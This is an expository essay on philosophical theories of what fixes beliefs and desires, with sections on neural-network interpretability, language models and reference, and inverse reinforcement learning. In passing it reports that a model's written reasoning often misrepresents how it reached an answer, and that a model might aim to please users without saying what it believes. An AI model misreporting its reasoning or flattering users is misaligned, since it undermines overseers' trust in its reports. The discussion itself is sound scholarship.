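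Williams responds with the example of a herder, who also has no language, but who remembers each sheep entering a pen and closes the gate after the eleventh. The herder plausibly believes that there are eleven sheep, and Williams sees no reason why a much better memory could not support a belief about millions. The example suggests that what a person can believe depends on how she processes her experiences as well as on what they are like. It does not show that Sally knows the number of grains, because the herder remembers each sheep and Sally does not remember each grain.

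### The machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave the best-known argument for looking at inner processing. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by searching an enormous table. Its designers have listed every conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and stored a sensible reply for each point in each one. The machine finds the conversation so far and prints the next reply. Nobody could build it, because even 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words would allow 10³⁰⁰ strings of words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the machine is logically possible, and it would answer whatever anyone typed as an intelligent person might.

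Block concluded that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet only one would behave intelligently, because they process information differently. If he is right, an assignment of beliefs and desires cannot be correct just because it makes the most sense of an agent's evidence and behaviour. It would make equally good sense of Blockhead, a machine that copies a person's behaviour by looking up its responses in a table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

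Williams and Pautz agree that Blockhead has no beliefs but disagree about why. Williams first proposed that a believer must have a separate inner state for each of her main beliefs, and Blockhead has no such states. Pautz objected that this requirement excludes too much. Suppose your brain switched every hour between its present organisation and a network that does not divide into a state for each belief, while your experiences and everything you are disposed to do stayed the same. It is hard to accept that you would have beliefs only every other hour.

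Williams accepts this objection and now lets the form of the interpretation vary with the creature. The interpreter looks for the most rational assignment of contents to Sally's inner words if she thinks in inner sentences, or to the parts of a creature's inner maps if it thinks in maps. Sally's assignment is therefore not a candidate for Blockhead, which is organised so differently.

Pautz excludes Blockhead because it is not conscious. Williams responds by imagining a creature that has all of Sally's conscious experiences but whose behaviour comes from a lookup table. He thinks it would be "as dumb as a toaster", so consciousness is not enough. Pautz could reply that this creature's experiences and actions lack the causal connections that Sally's have. He would then need to explain which connections matter without relying on the hidden processes he wants to leave out.

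Appealing to inner words raises a separate problem. Suppose your inner words for red and green swap places throughout your brain for ten seconds, without changing what you see, say or do. If each word keeps its usual meaning, you believe during those ten seconds that grass looks red. Pautz finds it obvious that your beliefs about colour would not change. An interpreter could avoid this result by giving the words new meanings for those ten seconds. But inner words rule out rival assignments only because each word must keep one meaning across many thoughts, so they rule out less if the interpreter lets meanings change more freely.

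### One metre apart

Williams uses perceptual content, inner words and substantive rationality together. He added substantive rationality to solve the bubble puzzle, which concerns Karl's beliefs about what lies beyond the region he can perceive and affect. Chalmers thinks perceptual content and inner structure are enough. He replies to the puzzle that a content fixed inside the region can also be used to think about what lies outside it.

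Suppose that Karl perceives things only up to 100 metres away, and that he can see when two things are one metre apart. If he has an inner word for this relation, he can combine 200 one-metre steps in a straight line to form an inner sentence about an object 200 metres away. If this sentence works as a belief, he believes that something exists farther away than anything he has perceived. Inner words for colours would similarly let him believe that an emerald he will never see is green.

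The argument requires perception to have parts that stand for objects, properties and relations, as many theorists think it does. It also requires a way to settle the meanings of Karl's logical words, and a link that carries content from perception into thought. For Chalmers, this link is *endorsement*, or taking what one perceives at face value. Karl sees that a mug is a certain shade of red and judges that it is that shade. If the perception and the judgement attribute the same colour, endorsement cannot lead from an accurate perception to a false judgement, so the interpreter should assign them the same colour.

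Williams questions whether "one metre apart" has a definite content even in perception. His theory gives functions to whole perceptual states, such as seeing a red, round thing, and it is not clear how to divide such a function among the parts of the state. It does not seem enough to say that a part means "one metre apart" if its function is to be produced by things one metre apart. We can define an artificial relation that holds between two things if they are one metre apart and both inside the bubble, or two metres apart with at least one outside. Everything that has ever caused Karl's perceptions was inside the bubble, and the interpreter can make the bubble large enough to include whatever his ancestors perceived. So the part seems to have the function of being produced by things in the artificial relation just as much as by things one metre apart.

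The difference matters when Karl thinks about something beyond the edge of the bubble. Suppose the edge is 100 metres from him and his inner sentence puts an object 200 steps away. On either interpretation, the first 100 steps reach the edge. On the artificial one, each of the other 100 steps is two metres long, so his sentence puts the object 300 metres away instead of 200.

This is the problem of green and grue applied to distances. Lewis would reply that being one metre apart is the more natural relation, but then naturalness rather than perception would settle the interpretation. Someone who shares Pautz's view could say that conscious experience presents distance itself, not a mixture of two distances with a boundary nobody can see. Williams allows that such a theory might help, but it would not help with every word. Pautz asks what makes Sally's inner word "plus" stand for addition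 rather than something like quaddition, and none of her experiences distinguishes the two.

### Valid inferences instead of rational agents

Chalmers also proposes a different standard for the contents that perception does not settle. Suppose Karl has an inner symbol, #. He infers both A and B from "A # B", and he infers "A # B" from A and B together. If # meant "or", his inference to A could go wrong, since A might be false and B true. If # means "and", all his inferences are *valid*, meaning that they cannot lead from truth to falsehood. The interpreter chooses "and" because it makes Karl's inferences valid, without asking whether Karl is reasonable.

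Chalmers calls his theory *two-tiered inferentialism*. Symbols in the first tier get their contents from perception or another independent source. Symbols in the second tier get theirs from the inferences that connect them to the first tier and to one another. He extends validity to cover reasoning about how to get what one wants, which involves desires and intentions that can be satisfied or frustrated rather than true or false.

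He prefers validity to rationality partly because philosophers disagree about whether seeing something is enough to justify believing it. But whichever side is right, the step from an accurate perception to the matching belief preserves truth. He also observes that rationality concerns what people *ought* to think. A theory that derives beliefs from natural facts would have to explain which natural facts make a belief rational, which is a huge task in itself.

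Using validity creates a new difficulty, because much good reasoning is not valid. When Karl has seen many green emeralds and infers that the next will be green, his premises could be true and his conclusion false. An interpreter who tried to make all of his inferences valid would have to distort what he thinks. She must therefore pick out a core set of inferences before she knows what any of the symbols mean. Chalmers acknowledges the problem. Williams argues that an inferentialist needs a general rule for identifying the key inferences for every concept that any thinker could have, from "carburettor" to the concepts of octopuses. Williams has no such rule but does not need one, because he assesses the rationality of the whole agent at once.

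Restricting the standard to core inferences makes it easier to allow for mistakes. If Karl thinks tails is due after a run of heads, an interpreter who follows Chalmers can accept that Karl is mistaken, because expecting tails after heads is not part of what gives "tails" its meaning.

Whether this is still interpretationism is partly a matter of definition. Williams finds inferentialism hard to distinguish from his own theory if it counts all of an agent's inferences and aims at rationality instead of validity. Neither he nor Chalmers is an interpretationist about perception, since both think its content is settled before anyone compares assignments. For the remaining symbols, both say the correct content is the one that does best by some standard, but Chalmers's standard is no longer the agent's rationality.

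### Looking inside a neural network

The fixed points may be easier to examine in artificial systems. Chalmers uses the term *computational interpretation* for deriving a system's attitudes from its algorithm, its computational states and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include the weights (numerical settings acquired in training) and the activations (temporary activity as the network processes an input). Chalmers's long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

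Such a log must record whole propositions and the system's attitude to each. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a network, it might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. The log must also show whether a proposition is the system's goal, something it believes, or something it is only supposing. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. On Pautz's view, by contrast, a network without consciousness would have no beliefs to log.

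Philosophical theories usually tie the content of a state to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. One well-known experiment provides evidence of both kinds. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained separate classifiers to work out from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the activity that corresponded to a black piece to match that for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

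Even here, the exact content is open to question. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that probes give very different results if researchers label the squares "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between these labels, so both descriptions carry the same information. A researcher can prefer the description that is simpler to read from the activations, but would then be adding a preference for simple contents, much as Lewis did with naturalness.

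Other methods fall short of a thought log in different ways. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it. But when Chalmers's sources gave such a model a sentence about a tower in Rome to complete, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. One would expect it to do so if it had a general belief about where the tower is. *Sparse autoencoders* describe a network's activity as a small selection from a huge list of features. One that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time and just under half seemed interpretable. Most of these corresponded to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on them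 a lower priority. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Work on goals and plans is more recent. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features inside a model influence one another while it writes a rhyming couplet, and found features for the word that would end the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams (not the Williams of the bubble puzzle) compared such features with human intentions. According to Friedman and Duede, he found that the features can represent outcomes at least ten words or word-fragments ahead but seem to lack the commitment of a real intention. For example, a model that has selected "hat" as the rhyme may still write a line that would also suit "cat".

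### Whether inner evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that findings like these are too fragile to establish what a model believes or intends unless researchers also study its behaviour in many settings. On the couplet, they point out that people who have settled on a plan often keep a second one available. The influence of "cat" might therefore be a sign of sensible planning rather than of a missing commitment. To find out, researchers would have to look at how the model plans more generally.

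Their main example is that people can *accept* something, meaning they act on it, without believing it. A forager may treat every unfamiliar mushroom as poisonous although she thinks most are harmless. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the stakes, so she would treat the mushroom differently in a quiz than at dinner. A probe that detects whether a network is treating a sentence as true could be detecting either state. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the stakes and the evidence separately, but Friedman and Duede think that designing suitable data for a probe would be a research project in its own right.

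Researchers have struggled even to find a stable sign of truth inside language models. One early probe failed when tested on sentences containing negations. Researchers later found patterns that generalise better, including two directions of network activity related to truth, one general and the other sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede report no consensus on whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that the models represent the world, but they too leave open whether the models' actions are stable and goal-directed enough for belief and desire.

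Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole body of the fish. Other researchers watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. By applying those, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. The example shows that behaviour can guide the study of inner mechanisms, but not that behaviour makes an inner state a belief. If Block is right, behaviour alone cannot do so.

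The disagreement with Chalmers is therefore smaller than it first appears. He treats use as evidence of content, and the Othello researchers tested their probes by changing the network's activity and watching its moves. Friedman and Duede accept that work on inner mechanisms can produce important results and that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. More varied tests could distinguish believing from accepting, because the two lead to different behaviour when the stakes change. But such tests could not distinguish "one metre apart" from the artificial relation that matches it throughout the bubble, because the bubble includes every setting in which anyone could run a test.

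## The view that the best explanation of behaviour decides

Some philosophers would choose among assignments of beliefs and desires the way scientists choose among theories that fit the same data. A physicist could say that gravity works differently in places nobody will ever observe, just as an interpreter could say that Karl's word for "one metre apart" means something else outside the bubble. Physicists ignore such theories because simpler ones explain the observations equally well.

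### Beliefs and tectonic plates

Simon Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman call their version of this view *objective interpretationism*. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein explains it by comparing beliefs with tectonic plates. Plates exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them, and it includes them if and only if they help to explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. Goldstein thinks they are as real as plates, not merely a way of talking. He adds that an agent can have them without structured representations in its head.

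The best explanation need not be the one that makes the agent most rational. When the kindly cook pours the musty sage, an interpreter can avoid attributing a mistake to her by attributing different utilities instead. Suppose she also forgets the salt and burns the onions that evening. Being in a hurry would explain all three, while the different utilities would explain only the sage. An interpreter who wants the best explanation can therefore say that she poured the sage by mistake.

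The comparison with plates is less helpful for understanding inner structure. The blog's author replied to Goldstein that geologists infer plates as things that cause what they observe. If beliefs cause behaviour in the same way, one might expect to find something in the head that causes it. Goldstein could answer that a cause need not be a separate part of a system. Inflation, for example, makes workers ask for higher wages, although it has no location in the economy.

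### New names from a language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the idea to language models. They begin with the opposing view that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to him because the original did. They argue that even a new sentence from a model can inherit its meaning in a similar way. Its words come from human writing, and it makes sense as a whole because the training data made sense, whereas a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

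New names are harder to explain on this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if nobody had called him that before. In another of their examples, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

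On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If the model had such an intention, the reference of "Marion Starlight" is easy to explain. If it had none, the reference must come from somebody else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- People who rated the model's answers during training might supply it, but models without this stage of training also seem to produce meaningful text.
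- The designers might supply it, but then a model whose designers wanted only to measure the probability of sentences would produce meaningless text, while an identical model that they meant as a chatbot would not.
- The person who wrote the prompt might supply it, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to generate the same prompt.
- Readers might supply it, which Lederman and Mahowald find the most promising suggestion. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain" only on nights before wet days. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frogs, though they would not be using an English word.

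Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names provide some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the designers' intentions are enough. Lederman and Mahowald link the model's own intentions only to the introduction of new names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing a model writes can have literal meaning without certain intentions, which they think language models cannot plausibly have. They conclude that all of this text is meaningless. The choice between these arguments depends on whether it is more obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre or that GPT-4 intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise on which most of a model's text has meaning but its new names do not refer.

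The intention might also belong to somebody other than the model. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that language models' personas are fictional characters that the models generate. We explain Hamlet's speeches by what Hamlet believes, without thinking that Shakespeare believed it too or that Hamlet existed. If a chatbot's persona is such a character, beliefs and desires could be part of the best explanation of the text without anything really having them. Goldstein and Lederman instead treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Both accounts can use the same attitudes to predict what the model will write next, so the dispute is about whether being part of a good explanation is enough to make those attitudes real.

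### What makes an explanation best

Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations by their accuracy, their power (the range of circumstances they cover) and how easily people can derive predictions from them. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to use but has no power, because nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. If a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may buy more tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

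They make a similar case for language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. If we say the model believes this, we can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. An explanation in terms of the network's weights would be far harder to use. But if the model contradicted itself whenever anyone asked about Lu, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would no longer explain much. If it did so on every subject, an interpretationist should say that it has no beliefs.

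The requirement that an explanation be easy to use is in tension with the claim that beliefs are objective. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter could effortlessly predict everything from physics, so it would have no practical need to attribute beliefs. If people have beliefs only because human observers can't easily make such predictions, then whether Karl has a belief depends on who is observing him. Goldstein and Lederman could avoid this by counting the steps in a calculation instead of asking who finds it easy, but they would still have to say how many steps are too many.

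Beliefs and desires of some kind may explain an agent's behaviour better than anything else does, even if no single assignment of them explains it best. Kindly and spiteful desires both make the cook's behaviour easier to predict than atomic physics does. The same problem arises with language models, which can behave quite differently when a user slightly rewords a question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two explanations. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single agent might want to please the user throughout and not always say what it believes. Both explanations attribute beliefs and desires, but they differ on what the model wants and when it is sincere.

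Philosophers of science usually compare theories by how well they fit the data, how simple they are, how much they cover, and whether they correctly predict what would happen in other circumstances. These standards can eliminate many assignments of beliefs and desires. If we interpret the cook who puts the musty jar back as spiteful, we must also attribute to her an odd view of what mustiness indicates, and how she treats a few other musty jars might show that she doesn't hold it. But Lewis's permuted assignments fit everything an agent does and would do after any course of evidence, so they match the ordinary assignment on fit, coverage and predictions about other circumstances. If explanatory standards are to exclude them, they must do so almost entirely on grounds of simplicity.

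### Tea, coffee and a rule

Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. An interpreter can split her behaviour in several ways into a goal and a method of pursuing it.

| Description | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values more |
| She wants coffee and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink she values less |
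| She wants neither and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever she values |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study such splits in general. They work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from what they do. They represent a person's goals with a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1. A *planner* turns any reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore covers everything besides goals that affects behaviour, such as false beliefs, biases and habits. A split is correct about behaviour if its planner turns its reward function into the person's actual policy.

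Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the interpreter already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help. They then prove a *no-free-lunch* result, which states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal, so the woman might want tea, coffee or something unrelated to drinks.

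This result is more extreme than Lewis's, but it also assumes less about the agent's rationality. Lewis's rival interpretations all describe an agent that conditionalises on its evidence and chooses the best option given its beliefs and desires, while Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to be as irrational as necessary.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the stakes by *regret*, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one, judged by the person's real reward function. Suppose a robot has to serve the woman a drink and knows only that she values each drink somewhere between −1 and 1. If it always serves tea, its regret could be as high as 2, since tea might be worth −1 to her and coffee 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, and no other way of choosing has a lower maximum expected regret. They also cite a general theorem that, for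 any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible. The woman's behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out high regret, though this does not make it likely.

### Preferring the simplest split

Results of this kind usually stop being a problem once an investigator prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones. The hypothesis that a woman wants coffee but perversely avoids it seems more complicated than the hypothesis that she wants tea. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The complexity of a split is the length of the shortest program for its planner and reward function together.

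They show how to construct three splits from any policy at all:

- The person values nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person gives the value 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate value.
- The person gives the value −1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate value.

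For the woman who always picks tea, the three constructed splits match the three descriptions in the table, one of which is sensible. But suppose that on dark mornings she reaches for the tea and takes the coffee tin by mistake. The sensible description is now that she always wants tea and sometimes misreads the tins. None of the three splits gives this description. If she values whatever she does, she wants coffee on dark mornings and never makes a mistake. If she values nothing, she makes no mistakes either. On the perverse split, everything she does is a mistake that loses her a full unit of value.

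Yet all three are almost as simple as any split that yields her policy can be. In the split with the shortest program, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three constructed splits. Each of their programs is therefore longer than the shortest by at most the length of those lines, which Armstrong and Mindermann call c. They also prove that any split has a mirror image, with both the planner and the reward function reversed, and that the lengths of the two differ by no more than c. If she wants tea and pursues it fairly well in one split, then in its mirror image she wants to avoid tea and pursues that aim very badly.

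Both proofs assume a programming language that can express the extra steps briefly, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. An artificial language could use the single symbol "0" for the true split and make every other split enormously long. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity still fails to identify the true split when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. For the two splits on which she values or disvalues whatever she does, this result assumes that the planner has access to the code of the reward function. Requiring only the goals, or only the planning, to be simple does not help either, because each of the three constructed splits has either the simplest possible goals or the simplest possible planning.

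Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true split is longer than the three constructed ones. These theorems do not prove the conjecture, but the paper gives several arguments for it. A true split has to record which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A true split would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The true split therefore seems to contain information that is not in the policy.

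Their arguments show that the true split is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the simplest account of the behaviour. If the woman's brain does work out how to get tea and sometimes misreads the tins, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The three constructed splits would then consist of the true one plus a few pointless lines. Similarly, someone could claim in physics that the universe began with nothing and that its only law is a list of everything that then happens, in order. The shortest program for this list might contain the real laws and starting conditions, and this possibility has not led physicists to give up on simplicity.

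A few lines can also make a large difference, because on the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the probability of a hypothesis. If the true split is 10 bits shorter than its mirror image, it starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. But another language might have a short command for taking the lowest-valued action and a long one for taking the highest, and in that language the mirror image could be 10 bits shorter. Enough data will outweigh the choice of language when two theories make different predictions, but the true split and its mirror image predict the same behaviour, so the choice of language decides between them however much behaviour we observe.

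### Assuming rationality

An interpreter can avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well. The woman then wants tea, though some ambiguity about people's goals can remain. Many systems for inverse reinforcement learning make the weaker assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human mistakes are not random. If a woman misreads the tins on every dark morning, such a system would infer that she wants coffee when it is dark.

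Natural selection would favour good planning over perverse planning only if animals' goals already matched what helps them survive and reproduce. The assumption therefore can't be defended just by saying that animals that regularly frustrated their own goals would presumably have died out. Selection acts on what animals do, so a thirsty animal that hates water and perversely drinks it survives just as well as one that likes water. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals certainly do not match what evolution favours.

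Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call the assumption of rationality *normative*, their term for any belief about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that an interpreter cannot learn from observation. They infer that people share such assumptions because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Davidson or Lewis could reply that some rationality is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, so the interpreter is using the word "want" correctly rather than adding a value judgement. But she would then reject any explanation in terms of wants that did not treat the woman as at least somewhat rational, so she is not inferring that rationality as the best explanation of the woman's behaviour.

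### Counting the mechanism as data

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which inner workings, which Chalmers and others use to fix content, could settle what someone wants. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand. Or she may think Bob has the better hand and want him to win, because she is in love with him and hopes to flatter him.

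Alice's call fits both explanations, but the calculations behind it could differ. In one program, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know whether she was after money or love, provided that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. If Alice were human, an observer could instead watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the observer would already be relying on many assumptions about people.

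Using evidence about the mechanism is normal explanatory reasoning. A doctor who has two explanations of a patient's cough orders a scan, which is not a normative assumption. But using such evidence changes the view Goldstein describes, on which the data of psychology are behaviour. The interpreter also still needs a theory of what the parts of the mechanism represent, and scientific standards of explanation may not supply one.

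In *Preferences as an Instinctive Stance*, Armstrong discusses a related objection from a reader called Veedrac, who argued that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replies that an agent's preferences are not a fact about the world. Attributing them means taking a stance towards the agent for some purpose, and the best stance for predicting behaviour may not be the best for working out what someone wants. He writes that a superintelligent machine could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." The theorems support only a weaker claim, that policies and program length don't determine the split. Someone who thinks that the calculation in Alice's head determines what she wants can accept all of them.

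### One way of planning for everyone

Another reply is that an interpreter should look for the simplest account of a whole population's behaviour, just as physicists use one set of laws for many experiments with different starting conditions. If people share a way of planning and differ mainly in their goals, the interpreter needs to describe the planning only once.

This excludes the rule-follower with no goals. If everybody had the same planner and the same empty reward function, everybody would behave in the same way, and they don't. It also counts against the idea that each person simply values whatever that person does. Suppose a description of human planning takes 10,000 bits and a description of one person's ordinary goals takes 500. For 1,000 people:

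- shared planning and ordinary goals: 10,000 + 1,000 × 500 = 510,000 bits
- each person values whatever that person does: about 1,000 × (10,000 + 500) = 10,500,000 bits

The second total is so large because each reward function has to include the full description of human planning, as well as the person's ordinary goals, to specify what that person does. But this assumes that the interpreter must write out each reward function separately. If the reward functions can all refer to one copy of the description, the total falls back to about 510,000 bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann's construction works for the population just as it does for one person. An interpreter can defend writing them separately by arguing that one person's goals can change without affecting anyone else's. That is a claim about how people work, similar to those scientists make whenever they divide a system into independent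 parts. It looks like explanatory reasoning, although program length alone does not require it.

Armstrong doubts that the ordinary split is as simple as it seems. He thinks evolution has given people machinery for understanding others by treating them as like themselves, so the split is simple for a human to use but may be complex for anything without that machinery. People once applied the same machinery to the weather. "Thor is angry" seemed to them a simple explanation of thunder, though a full account of an angry god would be much more complex than the theory of electromagnetism. This is a good reason not to trust a feeling of simplicity, but describing human planning only once makes an explanation shorter whether or not it feels simple.

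A population also makes it harder to treat one person as perverse. If everyone else pursues goals in the normal way, an interpreter who says that one woman in the thousand wants coffee but avoids it has to mark her as an exception. Just picking her out from 1,000 people takes about 10 bits, which makes this hypothesis roughly a thousand times less probable than the hypothesis that she pursues goals normally too.

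This does not help if the interpreter says that everyone wants the opposite of what people normally take them to want, and pursues it perversely. That description makes no one an exception and is about as short as the ordinary one. Lewis's appeal to typical roles gives a better answer. If a state leads nearly everyone who has it away from coffee, it is an aversion to coffee, and calling it a desire for coffee misuses the word. This answer requires no view about which goals are good or sensible, but it relies on what "desire" means, not on the simplicity of the explanation.

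## The view that some of the indeterminacy is real

An interpreter could know everything a woman would do and everything that goes on in her head, and still find that several assignments of beliefs and desires fit her. Some philosophers accept that different assignments can be equally correct, and no longer look for a standard that would always leave only one. The best-known arguments for this kind of conclusion are W. V. Quine's two arguments about translation, which have quite different consequences for belief.

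### Quine's two arguments

Quine imagines a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a second translator could guess "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" and pass every test too, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one.

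The first translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to show that the word refers to whole rabbits. But the second translator can translate the words for "is the same as" as "is part of the same rabbit as", which makes "yes" the right answer for parts too. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which things the speaker's word refers to.

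This conclusion changes little of what we say about belief. The two translations are true on exactly the same occasions, so the speaker's belief is true on both or false on both. For the purpose of predicting behaviour, Lewis distinguished beliefs only by the possible worlds in which they are true, and by that standard the two translators attribute the same belief. A philosopher who also distinguishes beliefs by the objects they are about must say it is indeterminate whether the speaker's belief is about whole rabbits or only their parts.

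Quine's second argument starts from the idea that two scientific theories could fit all possible observations and still differ. Suppose theory A is ordinary physics, while on theory B everything in the universe, rulers included, undetectably doubles in size every night. Two translators who both accept theory A translate everything a speaker believes about the physical world. They agree about her sentences for rain and rabbits, but one translates the rest of what she says as theory A and the other as theory B. They can't settle this by asking her whether things double at night, because they disagree about how to put that question in her language.

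If there is no fact about which translation is right, there is no fact about which theory she believes. One of the theories may be true and the other false. Quine later stopped claiming that such theories would contradict each other, but he still counted them as rivals.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines theories in every science, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because two translators who accept the same physical theory, and so agree on all the physical facts, can still disagree about what a speaker believes. The philosopher Robert Kirk answered that this shows translation is indeterminate only if matching up observation sentences captures all the facts about translation. That assumption already implies indeterminacy, without any premise about scientific theories.

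Both of Quine's arguments depend on his view that only what people are disposed to say in observable circumstances could settle a translation. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne traces this view to verificationism, which ties the meaning of a claim to the observations that would test it. A philosopher who thinks the processes in a speaker's head could also help settle a translation can reply that Quine has not shown that they leave the choice open.

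### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis on ties

Davidson accepted a version of the first argument. One interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to apply to cities in Italy. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every such sentence is true on both interpretations or false on both. Nimtz (2005) argues that even someone who shares Quine's and Davidson's behaviour-based account of language can avoid concluding that reference is indeterminate.

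In another of Davidson's cases, the interpretations differ over belief. A woman calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say either that she means green by "blue" and correctly believes that emeralds are green, or that she means blue and falsely believes that emeralds are blue. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains Davidson's view that an interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together. He thought that either combination would be acceptable here if the interpreter used it consistently.

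The example leaves out evidence that could favour one interpretation. If the woman also calls grass "blue" and the sky "green", she has probably swapped the two words. If she calls grass "green" but puts emeralds with sapphires when she sorts stones by colour, she probably takes emeralds to be blue. Davidson's claim applies only where no such evidence favours either interpretation.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reaches a similar view by considering how we predict behaviour. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to take this stance, and may say that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early. According to Dennett, to believe something is to be a system to which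 "the best (most predictive) interpretation" attributes that belief. He accepts that two interpretations can be in "a tie for first", and that nothing then makes one of them the true one, but he holds that the patterns in behaviour that both pick out are still real.

Dennett's concession covers a lot, because the permuted assignments, on which the cook secretly hopes for a lifeless universe, predict her behaviour exactly as well as the ordinary one does. The ordinary assignment could be better by Dennett's standard only because people find it easier to use.

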